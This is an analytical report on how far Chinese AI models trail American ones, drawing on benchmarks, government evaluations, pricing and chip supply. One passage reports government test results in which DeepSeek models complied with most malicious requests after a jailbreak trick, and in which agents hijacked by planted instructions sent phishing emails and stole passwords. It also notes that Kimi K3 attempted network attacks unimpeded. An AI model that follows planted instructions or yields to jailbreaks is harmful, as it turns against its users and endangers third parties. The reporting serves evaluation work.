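Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into chess-style ratings. The formula is almost the same as CAISI's but uses the rival model's rating in place of the task's difficulty. The difference between two models' ratings therefore predicts how often people will prefer one to the other.

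Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used these ratings to conclude that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

This percentage is meaningless because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would rise to 8.4%. Arena's predictions would stay the same in both cases, because they depend only on the difference in points. A 39-point difference gives odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, so the American model should win about 56% of comparisons, leaving ties aside.

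A person choosing a chatbot might reasonably call that gap closed, but Arena ratings are weak evidence of how well models do work that most of the site's visitors never ask for or could not judge. By the end of that March, no Chinese model on Epoch AI's index matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can improve their Arena ratings by privately testing variants of a model and by training on data from the site.

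Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, and to around 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. As the table above shows, a given difference in ability produces a small gap in scores on easy tests and a large one on tests of middling difficulty. The falling percentage could therefore mean that Chinese models are catching up, or that the tests have become easy for both countries' models.

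### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the Intelligence Index that many news reports quote. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version as a weighted average of nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company chose the weights itself, and four of the tests make up 60% of the total.

The average is easy to understand, but it counts a ten-point gain on an easy test the same as a ten-point gain on a hard one. The weights also change between versions. A month before Kimi K3 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted its index towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps and uses tools. By scaling01's count, these tasks and short coding problems then made up 58% of the index, so it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability. Artificial Analysis now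 offers a separate Progress Index, based on item response theory, for comparing models released years apart.

### How far behind was Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. To calculate the backward-looking gap, scaling01 used the nearest American models above and below Kimi K3, counting only those that had set a record when they came out. Claude Opus 4.8, the model below, came out 49 days before Kimi K3, and Fable 5, the model above, came out 37 days before it. Kimi K3 was therefore between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. Interpolating between the two scores gives 1.5 months.

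Epoch had not yet scored Kimi K3 on its index, so scaling01 calculated a provisional score of 155.5 from the first test results that Epoch and Moonshot had published. This put Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which makes the gap 4.4 to 5.3 months. The best estimate was close to the top of that range because Kimi K3's score was much nearer to GPT-5.3 Codex's.

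The forward-looking calculation estimates when a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had scored Mythos only on its own version of the index, and outsiders converted that score to about 161 on Epoch's scale. scaling01 then extended the trend of the best Chinese models, which would reach 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Moonshot's scores have risen faster than that trend and would reach 161 in late December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement.

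| Measure for Kimi K3 | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch's index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch's index, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, Moonshot's trend | 8.6 |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, trend of all the best Chinese models | 11 |

The trend lines give longer gaps because they are fitted as if Kimi K3's jump were partly luck. If Kimi K3 marks a lasting improvement in Chinese models, the comparison with the nearest models measures the gap more accurately.

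The forward-looking figures are less dramatic than they seem because they count from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, rather than from July, when Kimi K3 came out. Counted from Kimi K3's release, the same forecasts implied a wait of about five to eight months, which is not much longer than the backward-looking gap on the same index.

Epoch AI's official score for Kimi K3, which it had published by 1 September, supports the middle of the table. The score is 157.3, higher than scaling01's provisional figure but still between the same two American models. Interpolating between them now gives a gap of 4.9 months, compared with an average of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. Epoch's 90% interval for the score is 154.7 to 159.7, so the gap could be roughly four to seven months even if the American scores were exact.

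The forecast's target may also have risen. Epoch's September data put Fable 5 at 162.5, while scaling01 had used 160, so 161 is probably too low for Mythos. Kimi K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model in that data, but this doesn't refute the forecasts because their earliest date was still months away.

The two indexes also lead to opposite predictions. If their trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would never catch up on Epoch's.

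The choice of tests probably explains this more than Epoch's more sophisticated statistics do. A blogger, datamager, applied item response theory to Artificial Analysis's data and got 1,846 for Kimi K3 and 1,900 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The frontier had risen by nearly 1,900 points on that scale in three and a half years, so the 54-point gap equals about five weeks of progress at the average pace. Kimi K3 was very close to the frontier on those tests whichever method is used.

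### Who chooses the tests

Moonshot reported results on 35 tests. Its model Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 involved images or agentic tasks, and none covered cyberattacks, biology or very long documents. Every developer has a reason to report the tests its model does well on, so even accurate results can make a model look better than it is.

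No neutral list of tests can replace it, because the right tests depend on the question. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, a skill that speeds up AI research, so someone worried about an intelligence explosion might take that result seriously. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Someone worried about hacking would care most about the government tests. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32% on them, while the top American models averaged 76%. The evaluators did not name those American models, so nobody else can look up their release dates and convert the difference into months. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured what those models can do rather than what the public can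 do with them.

Another problem with public tests is that their questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or by design. Undisclosed tests avoid this. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI used nine tests, including two that were not public, and found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public tests or picked the ones that suited it, and CAISI's selection may have been unusually hard on Chinese models. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. But it built one of the undisclosed tests itself, and outsiders cannot check whether that test is fair. CAISI also weighted five fields equally, so one cyber test, on which DeepSeek did badly, counted as much as three mathematics tests combined, on which DeepSeek was within three percentage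 points of GPT-5.5.

CAISI's parent department also administers the chip export controls, so it has an interest in the size of the measured gap, though it is not obvious whether a large or small gap would suit it better. A large gap suggests that the controls are working, and a small one could justify tightening them.

Chinese state media also have an interest in how large the gap appears. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated Stanford's 2.7% figure, which was by then seven months old, and quoted a Tsinghua University dean who put the gap at two to three months without explaining how he measured it. But it also quoted another Chinese expert on China's weaknesses in difficult reasoning and tool use.

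Private evaluators also have ties to AI companies. Google DeepMind paid for the research paper behind Epoch's index and employs two of the paper's five authors. Artificial Analysis uses Claude, GPT and Gemini models to judge some of the answers in its current index. It uses models from three companies to prevent any one model from favouring its own family, but all three companies are American.

These interests are a reason to compare evaluators who used different tests. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150, which puts the gap at eight to nine months or slightly more. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore unlikely to result only from its undisclosed tests or its position in the US government.

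## How close Chinese models have come

People who say that Chinese laboratories cannot build competitive models may mean that those models cannot match the best model an American company has released, are not good and cheap enough to win users, or cannot keep pace with the models American laboratories have not released.

No Chinese model has matched the best released American model across a broad range of tests, although several have come within months of it. Chinese models clearly do win users, so the claim that none has matched the American models is false by that standard, but by December 2026 the best of them had lost much of their price advantage. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models, but indirect evidence suggests that the gap between those is larger.

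### From DeepSeek R1 to DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), R1 was more cost-effective than similar American models, and its release upset stock markets around the world. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the fall in American technology shares at $1 trillion. R1 was close behind the frontier. It scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 141.0 for o3-mini, a small model OpenAI released eleven days later.

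In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." This was fair for software engineering and cyberattacks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, but less fair for general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 89.8%.

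Two months later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking became the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 93% on one set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5's 92%. But on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it solved 40%, while GPT-5 solved 74%.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was similarly uneven. CAISI estimated an overall lag of about eight months, which is an average across fields where DeepSeek was almost level and fields where it was far behind.

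| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Software engineering, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Software engineering, undisclosed test (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning, undisclosed test (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

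The most informative comparison is between the two software tests, one public and one undisclosed. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on the undisclosed test, while GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both, so the undisclosed test is not simply harder. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public test, or the model may be bad at the work in the undisclosed test, which is rewriting command-line tools in a different programming language. CAISI's results are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but either way the public score made the model look closer to GPT-5.5 than it was on unfamiliar work.

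Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Scores on the index suggest that the lag later shrank a little. Kimi K2 Thinking scored below OpenAI's o3, which was nearly seven months older. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. Both comparisons are uncertain because the scores have wide margins of error.

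Epoch AI also compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. This is nearly a comparison between China and the United States, because Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models for most of 2026. Since January 2026, open-weight models have lagged by four months on average, and their scores have been an average of 8 points lower. That is about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag was only four months because American models were improving so quickly in early 2026 that they gained 8 points in that time.

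### The Kimi K3 episode

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that the top three models on its index now came from three different laboratories and were within three points of each other: Claude Fable 5 had 60, GPT-5.6 Sol had 59 and Kimi K3 had 57.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone," and it had some evidence. On Arena, a site where visitors vote between two answers, Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking.

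Kimi K3 also did well on tests that, unlike Arena, don't depend on public votes, which may favour a pretty web page over a correct one. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on a test of automating routine work in business software. It came second to Fable 5 on a test of long office projects that Artificial Analysis keeps private, so Moonshot could not have trained on the questions. But when Kimi K3 couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer 51% of the time, compared with 39% for Kimi K2.6.

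#### The cyber tests

A week after the announcement, the British and American testing bodies published their results on cyberattacks. They gave Kimi K3 two kinds of task.

One was a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through the steps without help.

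The other was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to build a working attack. It earns partial credit for intermediate stages, such as making the program crash. The most serious outcome is *arbitrary code execution*, meaning the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

| Result | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
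|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at it in June. It completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models managed six and seven. But it produced no attacks of the most serious kind, while the best American models produced one for about half the flaws.

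The test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and based their overall rating of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Still, the result fits CAISI's earlier findings, in which hacking was also among the weakest areas of DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

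An open-weight model can be dangerous even if it scores lower. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting these attacks, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without supervision. A government might reasonably worry more about a model that is mediocre at hacking but available to everyone than about a more capable one that a single company controls.

#### What happened next

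By 6 August, Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third place to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, ABC News reports. The ranking exaggerates the change, because a model can lose six places without falling far behind when several companies are only a few points apart. Axios had warned in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were building newer systems that could restore some of their lead.

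The claim that China had caught up was therefore roughly true of website design and office work for a few weeks, but it was wrong about cyberattacks. On Epoch's broader index, Kimi K3 was about five months behind at release.

### How a new index changed the gap

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Kimi K3 was also 3 points behind the leader in July. In Moonshot's own tests, the new model performed about as well as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, also reports allegations about paid influencers around the launch, which are a reason to discount enthusiasm on social media.

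Four days later, Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a new version. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, and Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped to 46. The gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one went from 3 points to 12, although no model had changed.

虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes Chinese models' fall out of the top 10 partly to the index's larger share of private tests and greater weight on complex agentic tasks, coding and science. Tests with undisclosed questions or answers rose from 45% of the index to 60%.

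The detailed scores suggest that the choice of skills mattered more than secrecy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found the widest gaps on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and Terminal-Bench-Science, in which models carry out scientific research tasks on a computer. Neither is among the index's private tests. Each test's contribution to the overall gap is the difference in scores multiplied by the test's weight:

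- On HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. The test has a weight of 10%, so it adds 0.10 × 31 = 3.1 points.
- On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5.5 scored 59% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 34%. The test has a weight of 15%, so it adds 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 points.

These two tests account for almost 7 of the 12 points. Terminal-Bench-Science's tasks are public, but the test was new to the index, so developers had had little time to prepare for it. A model that does well only because its developer prepared for a particular test will usually do worse when the test changes, even if the new questions are public.

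Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best model in the world on one of the nine tests, scoring 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of practical jobs on a computer's command line. A company that wanted a model for such work could sensibly have chosen it over every American model, but a physics laboratory would have had good reason to choose an American one.

Another result from the old index supports the change. In August a small Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, scored 52, one point behind a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about sixty times as many parameters. Willison (2026) called the result "truly astonishing", and it may be, but such a small gap between models of such different sizes probably also means that the index has become too easy to distinguish the best models well.

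### The standings in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index on 8 December with a score of 65. The best Chinese models were MiniMax M4, released on 3 December, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, both with 47. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places, and the tenth-placed model scored 51. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* also gives MiniMax M4 a score of 47 but ranks it 41st of 99 rather than 12th, probably because the page lists different settings of the same model separately.

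The table shows how the gap on this index moved during the year. The April figure for China covers only open-weight models.

| Date in 2026 | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| 23 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
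| 27 October, new index | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| 8 December, new index | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable. The index had also changed earlier in the year. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 points in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) at the end of April, but 44 in July. Most of the apparent growth in the gap, from 3 points in July to 18 in December, therefore comes from changes to the tests.

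The growth in the gap from 12 points to 18 is real, since the tests stayed almost the same. In six weeks the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. But six weeks is a short time, and new models arrive in bursts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released major models in November. In *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, a review of M4, the Chinese blogger 有机大橘子 (2026) wrote that several other Chinese companies were said to have postponed their next releases until January. A comparison made then could look quite different. Converting the 18-point gap to months would also require knowing which older American model scores about 47 on the same tests.

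MiniMax M4 is evidence of how quickly a Chinese laboratory can improve. MiniMax's previous flagship, M3, scores 19 on the new index, 28 points below M4. On Terminal-Bench-Science, M3 solved fewer than 1% of the tasks and M4 solved 43%, well above Kimi K3.1 Pro's 34% in October, according to the Chinese news report *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (凤凰网, 2026). At least one of the weaknesses the new index exposed could therefore be partly fixed within weeks.

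#### GDPx

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched a benchmark called GDPx on 1 November. It has 206 tasks in eleven fields where the firm expects the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, law, biology, quantitative trading and AI research. The tasks are so hard that the best model on launch day, Opus 5.5, scored 12%.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top four places, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon came fifth and sixth. Neon scored 10.1%, so no Chinese model can have scored higher than about half of Astra's score.

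The underlying difference in capability may be larger, because OpenAI and Anthropic use safety filters that block some requests about biology, cyberattacks and alignment research, and blocked requests count as failures. But someone who needs help with biology gets no more from a model that refuses than from one that can't do the work.

GDPx and the Artificial Analysis index come from different evaluators and use mostly different tasks, which makes their agreement more convincing than either result alone. Both test demanding professional work, mostly in English. Artificial Analysis describes its index as primarily text-based and measures other languages separately. The index leaves out video generation, where Gul considers ByteDance's Seedance one of the most capable systems. He suggests that no single Chinese company may ever overtake the top American laboratories on everything, but that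 different Chinese companies might beat them at different things.

### Winning users

A model can be popular without being the best in the world. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month.

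These figures show that Chinese companies can build models people want to use, but they don't show how much of the world market those models have. Someone can download a model and never run it. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also count text rather than money, so a cheap model that processes millions of routine documents looks bigger than an expensive one that does a small amount of valuable work.

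Better models are not always more popular. Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when it came out, but after a month it had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Some buyers have reasons to avoid Chinese models that are unrelated to ability. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. When DeepSeek's models worked as agents, they were twelve times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by the testers. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in the simulations. Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about a quarter of the Chinese government's talking points when CAISI asked about them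 in Chinese, but only 7% in English. A bank might care much more about the hijacking than about the talking points.

### The shrinking price advantage

For much of 2025 and early 2026, low prices were the main argument for Chinese models. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) spent $371 to run its whole index on Kimi K2.5, less than a quarter of what it spent on Claude Opus 4.5.

Moonshot then raised its price per million *tokens* of output from $4 for Kimi K2.6 to $15 for Kimi K3. A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word. In July an average task on the index cost $0.94 with Kimi K3, about half the $1.80 it cost with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but only slightly less than the $1.04 it cost with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much weaker but cost only $0.04 a task.

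By December at least two American models were both better and cheaper per task than the leading Chinese ones.

| Model | Country | Score on the index | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | United States | 57 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | United States | 51 | $0.96 |
| MiniMax M4 | China | 47 | $1.74 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 47 | $3.68 |
| GLM-5.4 | China | 42 | $5.08 |

M4's low price per token can be misleading because the model uses so many tokens. MiniMax charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, compared with medians of $2 and $10 for similar models. But M4 wrote 143 million tokens to complete the index, twice the median. It also read 13.9 billion, because a model that works through a task in many steps has to reread its earlier work repeatedly. M4 was also slow, averaging 17 minutes per task, compared with a median of 13. 有机大橘子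 found that even a simple web page usually took it at least ten minutes.

虎嗅网 concludes from these figures that the price advantage of China's leading models has almost disappeared. That is true when they are compared with OpenAI's cheaper models, but not with Anthropic's. Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task when the new index came out, nearly six times as much as M4, and Fable 5.1 cost $13.04. A buyer choosing only between Anthropic and MiniMax would have to decide whether 11 or more extra points were worth the higher price.

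The price advantage also holds for simple work. When Kan and colleagues compared the best GDPx scores available at each price, OpenAI's models led at almost every price, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash narrowly qualified as the best at the cheapest end. In the spring, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

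Even the earlier advantage was less clear than people often assumed. In 2025, CAISI found an American model that matched DeepSeek V3.1's performance and cost 35% less on average. All these comparisons use the prices companies charge, which may be higher or lower than what the models cost to run, so they can't show whose technology is more efficient.

Some customers would choose an open-weight model at any of these prices. A hospital that cannot send patient records to another company can run Kimi K3 on its own computers, and a programmer can adapt it in ways that OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow with their best models. M4 may not offer these advantages yet. MiniMax promotes it as competitive with the best open models, but Artificial Analysis still labelled it proprietary in early December.

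### Keeping pace with unreleased models

People who fear an intelligence explosion care more about the models already doing research inside the laboratories than about those the public can use. Outsiders cannot directly measure the gap between American and Chinese internal models, but past releases give some idea of how much a comparison of public models can miss.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, but did not release o3 until April 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the released version of o3 scores 147.3 and R1 scores about 139. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and thirteen months after its announcement. Thirteen months probably overstates the lag a little, because OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, but counting from the release date could understate the lag by up to four months.

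Similarly, Claude Opus 5 was leading the index three weeks after Kimi K3 came out. Training and testing a large model takes much longer than that, so Anthropic almost certainly had some version of Opus 5 when Axios declared the American lead gone.

Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so a fair comparison should include them. MiniMax is developing M4.1. Its head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, expects the gap to Claude Opus 5.5 to narrow but would not promise that M4.1 would beat it, according to 凤凰网. Opus 5.5 was on sale in October and has since lost first place to Fable 5.2. If Lee won't promise that M4.1 will beat Opus 5.5, MiniMax is probably not secretly ahead. This is evidence about only one company, though, and Lee may have been cautious.

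Low scores in hacking will also become harder to interpret. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that it removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights. If so, Moonshot may have a more dangerous version than the one outsiders can test, as American laboratories do. A future government test might then measure what Moonshot was willing to publish rather than what it could build.

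Chinese laboratories have repeatedly built models as good as the American ones of four to fourteen months earlier, so the evidence does not support the word "cannot". Whether that is close enough depends on how much an American laboratory can achieve during that lag with models that nobody else has.

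## What holds Chinese labs back and what helps them follow

The best-supported explanation for the Chinese lag is a shortage of advanced chips. Chinese labs have still stayed within months of the frontier because following is cheaper than leading, they have found ways to use American chips despite the export controls, and some have probably trained on the answers of American models. In the autumn of 2026, the US government and American companies began to block these uses of American chips and models.

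### What a laboratory does with its chips

A rule of thumb gives the number of calculations in a training run:

calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training data

DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Nvidia's H800 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at full speed and perhaps 35% of that in practice, so a single chip would have needed about 300 years. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished in under two months.

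The researcher Will DePue applies this rule to newer models in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Blackwell is Nvidia's successor to Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H800. DePue estimates that Kimi K3's final training run used 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, though it could have been 1,000 to 8,000 chips. He estimates that MiniMax M3 needed only about 500 to 600.

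A shortage of chips can still hold back large Chinese companies, even though they have many more than the final training run used, because that run is a small part of the work. A laboratory with few chips can test fewer ideas beforehand and has to test them on smaller models. Serving the customers of a popular model can also take far more chips than training it did.

Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI put a great deal of compute into research on the next generation, while Chinese companies used most of theirs just to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem, and that money never had been. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2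 model says the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, however, told investors in May 2025 that his company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. It is also more comfortable for a lab to blame a lag on a shortage of chips than on weak research. But Lin's account is plausible because it is specific and did not make Alibaba look good.

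Open weights relieve part of Chinese labs' chip shortage. When Moonshot publishes a model, cloud companies elsewhere can run it on their own chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American infrastructure now helps Chinese models spread this way. Moonshot gains users without supplying the compute, but it may earn little from them, and it gets no extra chips for research.

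### How much compute each country has

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper Barath Harithas wrote while at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. China's total was made up of about 790,000 chips that Nvidia sold before a ban in 2023, 1.9 million weaker Nvidia chips that met later rules, and 1.9 million Huawei chips. The total left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Much of it was a projection, and the US government later blocked sales of the H20, the main weaker Nvidia chip, for about three months in 2025.

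Counting chips understates the American advantage because chips differ so much in computing power. An H20 does only about 15% as many calculations per second as an H100, the standard Nvidia chip of 2023, so analysts often convert chip counts into H100 equivalents. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That was roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents.

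The world had the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of that total, or at least 14 million. This makes the American advantage over China about seven to one instead of three to one. Google alone has about 5 million, more than twice China's total.

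Dan Wang also gives a ratio of seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), though he may be relying on similar data. These figures are for ownership, and Chinese companies rent some American-owned chips, so the ratio for compute in use is probably somewhat lower.

The gap between individual labs can be much larger. 虎嗅网 cites a December 2026 estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic would each control the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s by the end of the year. ByteDance's AI lab would have a fifth as much computing power as either, and DeepSeek less than a thirty-sixth. The B300 is a Blackwell chip that does roughly two and a half times as many calculations per second as an H100.

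| What the estimate covers | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips, end of 2025 (CSIS) | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 |
| Total compute, November 2026 (Freedom Frequency) | not given | not given | about 7 |
| Chips produced in 2026, in B300 equivalents (Feith) | 6.89 million | 62,000 to 160,000, Huawei only | 43 to 111 |
| Single laboratories, end of 2026, in B300 equivalents (虎嗅网) | OpenAI and Anthropic, 1.8 million each | ByteDance, about 360,000 | 5 |
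| Single laboratories, end of 2026, in B300 equivalents (虎嗅网) | OpenAI and Anthropic, 1.8 million each | DeepSeek, under 50,000 | over 36 |

Because a model comes from one laboratory, Harithas thinks what matters is whether China can supply a single laboratory with enough chips, not how national totals compare. In his view, China already had enough for a cluster of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American clusters when he wrote. He expects supplying one laboratory to become much harder by 2030, when a single frontier model may need millions of chips.

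American compute is also spread out. According to the title of Epoch AI's article, frontier labs use less than half of the world's total. But the American stock is so large that a small share of it can still give a lab more compute than a large share of China's would. American companies also benefit from mostly using a few well-supported types of chip. A Chinese company with a mix of H800s, H20s and Huawei chips cannot easily train one model on all of them.

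### Chips made in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures most of them. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML has never been allowed to ship one to China. SMIC instead uses older machines and prints each fine pattern in several overlapping passes. It reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022, which was further than most experts had thought possible, but every extra pass adds time and increases the chance of defects.

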